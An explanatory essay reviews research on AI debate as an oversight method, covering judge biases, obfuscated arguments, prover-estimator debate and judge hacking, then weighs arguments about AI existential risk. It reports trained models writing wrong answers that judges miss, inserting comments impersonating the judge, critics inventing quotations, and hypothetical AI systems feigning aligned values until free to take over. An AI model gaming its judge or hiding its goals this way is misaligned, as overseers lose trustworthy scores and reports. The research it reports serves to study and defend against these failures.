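But judges don't make mistakes independently, because some questions mislead most people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. For one story, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdict had picked the culprit. The majority verdict of three such judges would be right 20% of the time, and a bigger panel would do worse.

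Group discussion didn't help judges pick the right side either. In one of Carro's experiments, small groups discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Six people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and seven from a right answer to a wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

More worryingly, AI judges in the minority on a panel gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The researchers instructed copies of one model to hold either a true or a false general belief, then had them discuss a debate. In panels of three, minority judges with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while those with the wrong answer adopted the right one in 18%. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

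This pattern reversed when the panels of seven contained different models with different personas, where minority judges gave up a right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 28%. The difference in the uniform panels is less certain, because it could be due to chance once confidence is taken into account. The instructions may also have made the models less likely to give up false beliefs than true ones. Nobody has shown that people on juries of like-minded members behave this way, but a lone dissenter giving in is weak evidence that the majority was right.

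### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

The judges in these debates had no reason to favour either debater, but someone checking a real AI system will often know its answer and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on three questions out of four.

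Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a debate without replies. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better than the rest. Reading both arguments may therefore help most when the AI is wrong and a judge is most needed.

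The second experiment closely resembles a failed search for holes in an argument. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4 was again right three times out of four. By the end, the freelancers were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Even those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer became more confident in the wrong ones.

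Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of an answer. A wrong answer about a Lojban sentence may translate most of the words correctly, so someone who looks up five words and finds no mistake will feel reassured, even if the sixth is mistranslated. The freelancers were about 74% accurate, while ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were 73% accurate.

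### What it is worth when one side has no answer

A judge who thinks one debater has made a point the other can't answer will usually feel confident about the verdict. None of these experiments asked judges whether a point had gone unanswered, so their confidence is the closest measure we have of whether they thought one had.

The results conflict. When Carro and colleagues combined their debate and discussion experiments, judges were right in 61% of all their verdicts after the debate, and in 75% of the verdicts they were at least 85% confident in. They were that confident in only about a quarter of verdicts. For someone who started out undecided, 75% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3, which is about the same as the ratio for a change of mind.

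In the detective stories, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side to be more persuasive without adding better evidence, which may have made judges confident for bad reasons. Judges also picked the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit went first, but 41% of the time when that debater went second. Carro's debaters, however, wrote their arguments simultaneously, and the researchers swapped the order in which the arguments appeared.

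The COVID-19 study used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard only one side, so after consultancies they would have done better by always saying 50%. Even after debates, they would have done better by always saying 70%, which would have scored about 0.21. They were especially overconfident when they felt more than 80% sure.

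A debater may also leave a false point unanswered because 100 words per turn is too few to reply to everything. Competitive debaters lose marks for ignoring an opponent's point, but Irving and colleagues want judges to give the win to a debater who refutes just one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. Otherwise a debater could win by making more claims than the opponent has room to answer. They admit that this rule is hard to apply when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each one.

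In 46% of the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning that decided the verdict. Another round would have lowered the judge's score only slightly, by about as much as giving the right answer a probability of 82% instead of 85%.

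## Can an opponent find the hole for you?

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could show the judge where Alice had gone wrong because he could count the primes himself. But an opponent can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of a long argument for it is faulty. AI systems can also train against a judge until they learn which faults the judge misses.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

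In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem" in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps hidden among many good ones. Both debaters may know that it fails, but neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. There are quick ways to show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without revealing that it is 3 times 5. Finding the factors of a very large number is much harder, and some common encryption relies on that difficulty.

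The honest debater applies a test of this kind to RSA-2048 and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factors below some point X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably answer such questions could use the answers to find the factors. The dishonest debater can then divide the range into 1,000 parts and claim that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so a judge who checks a few of them will probably find nothing wrong.

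The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists the other's has a hole but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. An opponent would then probably have found any mistake in the proof, so the failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. Failing to find a mistake in the claims about factors is almost no evidence for them. Obfuscated arguments are a problem when the judge can't tell how likely the opponent was to find the flaw.

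### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

The problem came out of experiments with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. Debaters who understood physics argued for right and wrong answers to problems that confuse most people. In early debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by a statement once someone challenged it. The researchers responded with stricter rules, requiring debaters to set out explicit claims and then focusing each round on one disputed claim.

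They also had to find suitable judges, since many of the online workers they first recruited weren't paying attention. They accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were careful readers who were unlikely to solve the problems on their own.

Under the new rules, dishonest debaters could still often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano give examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the argument splits into smaller and smaller claims, and at the early splits it is unclear which half contains the mistake. They saw no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

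They also give a recipe for such arguments, which works even for a silly example. Suppose a debater wants to argue that a closed bakery is open. The debater claims that a hidden coin shows heads, and that if it shows heads, the bakery is open. Exactly one of these claims is false, because logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The debater can split each claim again using another coin, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. In a real debate, the debater would replace the coins with statements about physics that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true.

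Honest arguments could be just as long. Two that the researchers had only partly written out already contained more than 20 claims each, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. In one of these arguments, the debaters' biggest disagreement over the smallest claims was about whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% likely to be true. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

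The experiments don't show how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the recipe may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics when they could have drawn on several independent lines of evidence.

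### Small arguments and robust ones

If the opponent can't say where to look, the judge can only check steps at random. The table shows what a judge learns from checking 50 steps and finding no flaw. It assumes that the judge recognises any flawed step they check, and that a sound argument has no flawed steps.

| Steps in the argument | Flawed steps if it fails | Chance of finding one | Confidence that it is sound, after starting at 50% |
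|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the argument can still hold with up to 99 flawed steps, perhaps because it draws on many separate pieces of evidence. If it fails, it has at least 100 flawed steps, so a small sample will almost certainly include one. In the first row, a single flaw makes the argument fail, and the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

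Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. An experienced doctor, for example, may be right to feel 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to write out steps that a layperson could check.

### Making the arguer point to the error

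Later researchers tried to solve the problem by changing who has to find what. In ordinary debate, Bob loses if he can't locate the hole in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express doubt without saying where the hole is. Alice then has to show that his doubts are unreasonable. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks it is that the answer is yes.
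2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims that are supposed to settle it. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the original question, she gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having predicted the wrong one.
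4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim for higher stakes.
5. When the remaining claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and Alice scores points if she correctly predicted which way Bob's last probability was wrong.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently say that each claim is 99.9% likely to be true but that one is certainly false, so the conclusion is false too. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and she gains almost nothing by pointing this out.

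Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant, messy function. The program is probably full of bugs, though neither the author nor the reviewer may know where. The reviewer can reasonably refuse to trust it, and the author then has to supply better evidence, such as tests that show it working.

The main theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not too much more computing power than she has who can keep her from profiting much from wrong answers, on average over many questions. But the upper limit on the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of claims per round. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the right answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. And Irving says in the comments that Bob has to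 know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments he couldn't defend against.

### The price of stability

Honest Alice has a harder job than before, since Bob can also doubt a good argument. To win, she needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the probabilities of the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

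Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with research on a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies found that it works, and Alice claims that a majority did. Her claim fails if ten of the 40 are worthless. If ten are, and they could be any of the 40, each study has a 25% chance of being worthless. The claim's chance of failing is 100%, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps that a single flaw would ruin, ρ is 1,000. For the argument in the table that fails only with 100 flawed steps, ρ is 10.

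Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects some true conclusions. If Alice can support a true answer only with an unstable argument, she loses, even if she knows every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the procedure can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. Training also takes far more debates when ρ is high. With five rounds, getting a useful signal takes on the order of 1,000 debates when ρ is 4, and about 10^15 when ρ is 1,000.

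The method is poorly suited to long proofs, because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. Barnes had objected in 2025 that the method rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, and that it didn't solve the examples from the physics debates. Irving agreed that the method left open how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice. It works best when Alice has plenty of independent evidence, but a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent.

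The first preprint of the theorem, from June 2025, had an error in its main result because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each claim given the answers to others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each claim's overall probability instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement drew 17 comments, several from researchers who know the subject well. Commenters questioned the method's assumptions and usefulness, but nobody pointed out the error. Barnes, who had helped to discover the problem the theorem addresses, said she was really impressed by the technical work.

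### Training until the judge is satisfied

So far the judge's detection rate has stayed the same as the argument got longer, but training can lower it. AI companies often improve language models by having them attempt many tasks, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If a person or another AI system gives the score, the model can raise it by being right more often or by learning which mistakes the judge misses. The latter is called judge hacking. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback could make a language model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

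Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small models and school arithmetic. One model solved problems, and a second, fixed model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With another judge, acceptance rose from 62% to almost 100% and accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

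In the first pairing, the judge initially rejected about 73% of wrong answers at a cut-off where it accepted 80% of right ones, which gave its approval a likelihood ratio of about 3. Late in training it rejected only about 14% of wrong answers, so the ratio could be at most 1.2 even if it accepted every right answer. The judge had not changed, but the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge missed.

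The wrong answers could look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31. The correct total is 41, yet one of the strongest judges accepted 31.

Better judges kept rejecting wrong answers for longer. The best judge in Wang's experiment still rejected about half of them late in training, and the accuracy of the models it judged changed little. When Wang instead rewarded the larger of the two models for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. So that model could have improved, but rewarding it for the judges' approval didn't make it more accurate.

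### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed. In the comparison condition, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and criticised it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

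The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, Alice's scores kept rising while her accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

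Kenton's team tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily without a critic. With one, it stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't learn to impersonate anyone.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
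| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained about 2 of the 4.7 points between the other two methods, or 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent. They care more that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

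### Critics who object to everything

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

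Even with the limit, Bob became a less honest critic. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but he scored points only when the judge rejected them. Late in training, he rarely conceded. Some of his objections pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, and he sometimes used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would accept a Bob who makes the strongest case he can for his side, whether or not it is true. They plan to discard his critiques after training and use only Alice's first answer, so his attacks mainly need to make her answers better. Such a Bob is more of a problem for someone reading the debate to find out whether Alice is right. If he objects to nearly every solution, his objection to this one is almost no evidence that it is wrong, and the reader has to check what he said.

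The team also tested whether Bob could find the errors. He became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded him for it, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So an opponent may be able to tell that an argument has a hole and still struggle to convince the judge.

An extra round helped when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and improved her solutions, though she also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

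Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with other models and easier mathematics problems, and judge hacking got worse during training. Their critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the longer debates, it first described the solution as seemingly correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions still became more accurate, perhaps because the judge remained more likely to accept better ones.

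Kenton and colleagues note that the model in the other experiment had already almost mastered its problems at the start. They think this led Wells's team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. The word limit on Bob may matter as much, since critics in both experiments won by overstating their case when they could. Neither experiment shows what would happen on questions without a checkable answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

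### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers can also use a critic without training it, to help a judge score answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried this with five pairs of language models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and argued for it, while a critic decided whether to agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

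The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. The other two pairs showed no clear benefit.

Elasky and colleagues think the successful pairs did well because the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and because the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Once a critic had spoken, the judges in those pairs checked much less of the work themselves and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. With only five pairs, the researchers can't fully separate these explanations from the possibility that debate works better for more capable models.

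*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same team, adds three tests on mathematics, two of which showed a benefit from debate. But in one of those two, the judge did just as well when it saw the answer without any arguments, so the critic may only have undone the harm caused by the proposer's persuasion.

The update also gives reason to doubt the successful judges. In the programming test with the strongest pair of Qwen models, the judge correctly identified 88% of the cases in which the critic was right, but only 47% of those in which the critic was wrong. The problems that fooled the critic were probably harder, which explains some of the gap. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said, although they had told it to verify the solution itself.

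More rounds of argument made no measurable difference for the more capable pairs, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. One commenter objected that this wasn't really debate, because the critic was free to agree and had no reason to attack. Another pointed out that the critic and judge in each pair came from the same family of models, so they might miss the same errors. If they do, the judge's agreement adds little to what the critic found alone.

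## Does the failure of objections to the case for AI risk support it?

Since the early 2000s, a small community of researchers has argued that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics have raised many objections, and the researchers have replied to most of them. Someone who can't judge the technical questions might treat this record as evidence that the researchers are right, much as a judge does when one AI debater can't answer the other.

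*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the case in three steps. First, if people build AI systems that are more capable than humans, those systems will probably pursue goals, partly because systems that pursue goals are useful. Second, their goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and most goals give a system reasons to seek control over everything. Third, the systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power. The conclusion is that the future will very likely be bad. Because the steps are only probable, the argument can be sound only in the looser sense, and a critic can weaken it by showing that a step is less likely than its defenders think.

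### Armstrong's 30% and 70%

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* that a reader who finds no flaw in an argument has learned only that they can't find one. Repeated failure by well-informed opponents is much better evidence that the argument is sound. He thought the AI risk argument got 30% of its strength from its content and 70% from the failure of counter-arguments. He would have put the second figure higher if the most prominent people in AI had seriously tried to refute the argument.

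Armstrong's example was Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. He and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had each written a reply. Armstrong said their replies mostly repeated old points with a different emphasis, and that answering such critics had become a paint-by-numbers process.

Armstrong didn't explain how he arrived at his percentages, but we can work out what they might require. Suppose the argument and the failed objections together raise someone's confidence in the conclusion from 1% to 50%, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 99. Ratios multiply, so a 30–70 split gives the argument a ratio of about 4 and the failed objections a ratio of about 25. Critics who never raised false alarms would then have to expose a flaw in 96% of flawed arguments. Medical reviewers, who knew their subject, caught about 30%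 of the major errors that researchers had planted in papers.

Someone also has to decide whether an objection has failed. Armstrong decided that objections he had helped to answer had failed, and he admitted this was a judgement call. He also wrote that repeated patching by defenders is strong evidence that an argument is flawed. But a defender may sincerely see a patch as a clearer statement of the original argument.

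### Experts who remain unconvinced

Commenters found several weaknesses in Armstrong's essay. One pointed out that if experts' failure to refute an argument supports it, their remaining unconvinced must count against it. Armstrong accepted this but called it a small worry, because he doubted that the experts were being rational about the subject. The economist Robin Hanson was the only person he could think of who had seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them.

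This answer undermines Armstrong's 70%. If most experts hadn't thought carefully about the argument, their failure to find a hole in it is weak evidence that it is sound, just as their disbelief is weak evidence that it isn't. His estimate relied on experts having searched hard for a hole, and by his own account hardly any had.

Another commenter said that if a hundred experts make the same mistaken objection, the later repetitions add very little. Armstrong replied that the repetition would show that the experts couldn't think of a better objection. The commenter answered that they might all have noticed the same obvious problem and stopped there. Others mentioned that someone who controls a discussion can let in only bad criticisms, and that critics would have had to read a great deal to find out what the AI risk argument was. Armstrong had linked to a long document with no summary. An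 argument that is hard to find will attract few good objections whether or not it is sound.

The case also covers many possible futures, and a single objection usually rules out only some of them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and would lower this to 18% if a particular objection succeeded. If the reader had given the objection a 50% chance of succeeding, its failure should raise the estimate to 22%, but if they had given it a 10% chance, the estimate should rise only to about 20.2%. Objections that defenders can answer with stock replies probably had a low chance of succeeding in the first place.

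Experts have paid more attention to the subject since 2013. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the same year, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts in general therefore don't dismiss the risk, but most of those surveyed didn't think catastrophe was likely.

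### Eight steps that most people accept

The economist Philip Trammell described a process that can make failed objections misleading even when everyone is honest. People who hear an unusual claim listen to a first round of arguments. Those who aren't convinced lose interest and leave. The rest explain their remaining doubts, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and again either leave or continue. How convincing they find each round depends partly on its strength and partly on chance.

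Suppose a case has eight steps, each of which convinces 80% of the people who hear it. Of 100 people who start, 20 leave at the first step, 16 at the second and only 4 at the last. Each of the 83 or so who leave has rejected a step that four out of five listeners accepted. The remaining 17 all believe the conclusion, and the numbers would be the same whether it was true or false.

The evidence looks overwhelming to the 17 believers. Everyone they know who has studied the whole case agrees with it, and most people who have heard the reply to any given sceptic's objection think the objection fails. But if all 100 people had to listen to all eight steps, most would still reject the conclusion.

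The process also protects the later steps from criticism. Only 21 people hear the eighth step, and all of them have accepted the first seven. If the first step is off-putting, or the person presenting it is rude, even fewer critics will get that far.

An outsider would learn more from the proportion of all listeners who end up convinced. If each of eight steps convinced 85% of the remaining listeners in a sound argument and 80% in a flawed one, about 27% of listeners would accept the whole sound argument and 17% the whole flawed one. A randomly chosen listener would then be 1.6 times as likely to be convinced if the argument was sound. But people who lose interest in an argument rarely tell anyone, so outsiders seldom know what proportion of listeners were convinced.

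### Who has looked for arguments against it?

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied Trammell's idea to AI risk. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Another forecaster in his group explained that someone who hears the case and thinks the risk is less than one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a professional dissenter.

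Sempere added that such people, if asked for their reasons, would probably give weak ones that defenders could easily answer, but might do much better if they had to work on them for years. He also worried that defenders answer each sceptic separately. He wanted someone to collect all the evidence on both sides and weigh it together, because a sceptic who loses one argument may not know the others.

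His group recognised that the same selection happens with true theories. Defenders of evolution also have more answers than most creationists they meet, so the effect only makes the balance of arguments less informative. Sempere put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and thought that estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong. He admitted that other people's arguments about AI might no longer be able to change his mind. Fantl's critics had the same worry about readers who dismiss arguments they can't fault.

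One commenter replied that critics may have put more effort into the question than believers, although it was shallower effort, like that of someone trying to win an argument at work or write a newspaper column. The field was also fairly old by 2023, and uneven effort matters less once people have examined a thousand arguments than when they have examined ten. Anyone can now read the arguments for themselves. The commenter also thought that people worried about AI were unusually willing to look for flaws in their own reasoning, and that social pressure outside their community discouraged taking the risk seriously.

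The age of the field is good evidence that people have looked for flaws, but weaker evidence that they have looked in the right places, since a thousand brief objections from people with the same background may all miss the same flaw. A serious search also takes a lot of time and effort. In 2023, the physicist Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought. He reports in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) that it took several months and was much harder than he had expected. Few people with only a mild interest in the subject will put in that much work.

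Sempere and his critics also disagreed about whether the case is a chain. He thought several separate things would have to happen for AI to cause extinction, so doubts about each should multiply. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has argued that breaking the risk into such steps produces estimates that are too low, because things can go wrong in many different ways. If Soares is right, refuting one route to catastrophe leaves the others open. Trammell's eight steps would then be a poor model of the case, though they may still be a good model of how people come to hear about it.

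### Grace's list of gaps

Grace's essay is partly an exception to Sempere's complaint, because she works on AI risk and set out to list the holes in the basic case. She warned that it might be possible to fill some of the holes, and that other people might have done so in essays she hadn't read.

One gap in the case for AI risk is that an AI system can have a "goal" in different senses. The case is strongest if AI systems are utility maximisers, which always do whatever will best achieve a fixed aim. Such a system has a reason to take control of anything that could help. But a system could also reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation. It would achieve its purpose without looking for unexpected ways to do so, and would not tend to become more single-minded. If the case is right about how hard maximisers are to control, companies also have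 a commercial reason to avoid building them.

Defenders can answer that people pay for systems that plan for themselves, since otherwise a person has to do the planning. Grace accepted that there was some pressure towards such systems but said that nobody had measured whether it was strong enough to cause a disaster. If this gap in the argument mattered, she wrote, demand might mostly be for systems like the ones behind ChatGPT and image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares wrote that AI systems increasingly operated as agents, so that description is now less accurate, though today's agents may still be far from maximisers.

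Another gap concerns how close an AI system's values have to be to ours. People disagree about what matters, and most of us wouldn't call it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values shaped the future. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replied that a face also looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. A system that learned human values as well as AI has learned faces might act on them better than people do.

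The usual reply is that a system can predict what people want without wanting it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Grace herself mentions the worst case, a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act. She thinks values will probably be close enough if developers avoid creating such systems. So the disagreement is about how likely these systems are to appear, and neither the comparison with faces nor the reply to it includes an estimate.

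A capable critic has looked for holes in the case for AI risk and found steps that lack support. This doesn't show that the conclusion is false, but it means people can't support the case by saying that nobody has found anything wrong with it.

### A book and its online answers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, argues that an AI far more intelligent than humans will kill everyone if it is built with anything like present methods. The book's website has a page of answers to common questions for each chapter. *Resources for Introduction* tells readers with an objection that there's a good chance they will find more about it there, and invites them to send in anything important that is missing.

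MIRI's communications staff helped to put the answers together. As with the lists that creationists and their critics compiled, finding a reply to an objection among these answers is little evidence for the case for AI risk. The invitation is good practice, but it means that a growing share of objections will have a reply, whether or not the replies are right.

*No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* collects many endorsements of the book by well-known people. The geneticist George Church called the book brilliant. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more careful, writing that exploring these possibilities helps bring out critical risks and questions. None of these short endorsements describes an attempt to find a flaw, so they are much weaker evidence than critical reviews by the same people would be.

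A critical review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals we intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques, including ones by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill.

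The open questions are a serious hole in the argument that everyone will die, but a much smaller one in the argument that there is a substantial chance of disaster. Many people who praised the book may believe only the weaker claim. A defender who answers an attack on the stronger claim with evidence for the weaker one makes the same switch as the astrologer.

### The charge that the case can't be tested

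One of the harshest critiques is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and make no predictions that anyone could test before it is too late. Millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could explain away any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

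Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares think training could similarly give AI systems unexpected goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. They argue that training is more like raising a child, because it directly adjusts every connection in an AI system. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too.

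Finally, they dispute the claim that we will get only one try. Car and aircraft makers improved safety by releasing a product, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. AI companies have made their systems much more obedient in the same way. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI can sometimes resist people but cannot defeat them, and in which developers can learn from its mistakes.

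Defenders have answers to all of this. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply, says that AI systems may not try to take over unless they know they could succeed. Other defenders accept that training controls behaviour more closely than evolution does, but say the training examples are still consistent with many possible goals. They also say that even if progress is gradual, developers will at some point have to trust a system that could take over. Developers may learn a lot from weaker systems first, but a system that waited until it was sure nobody was testing it would have passed all their earlier checks.

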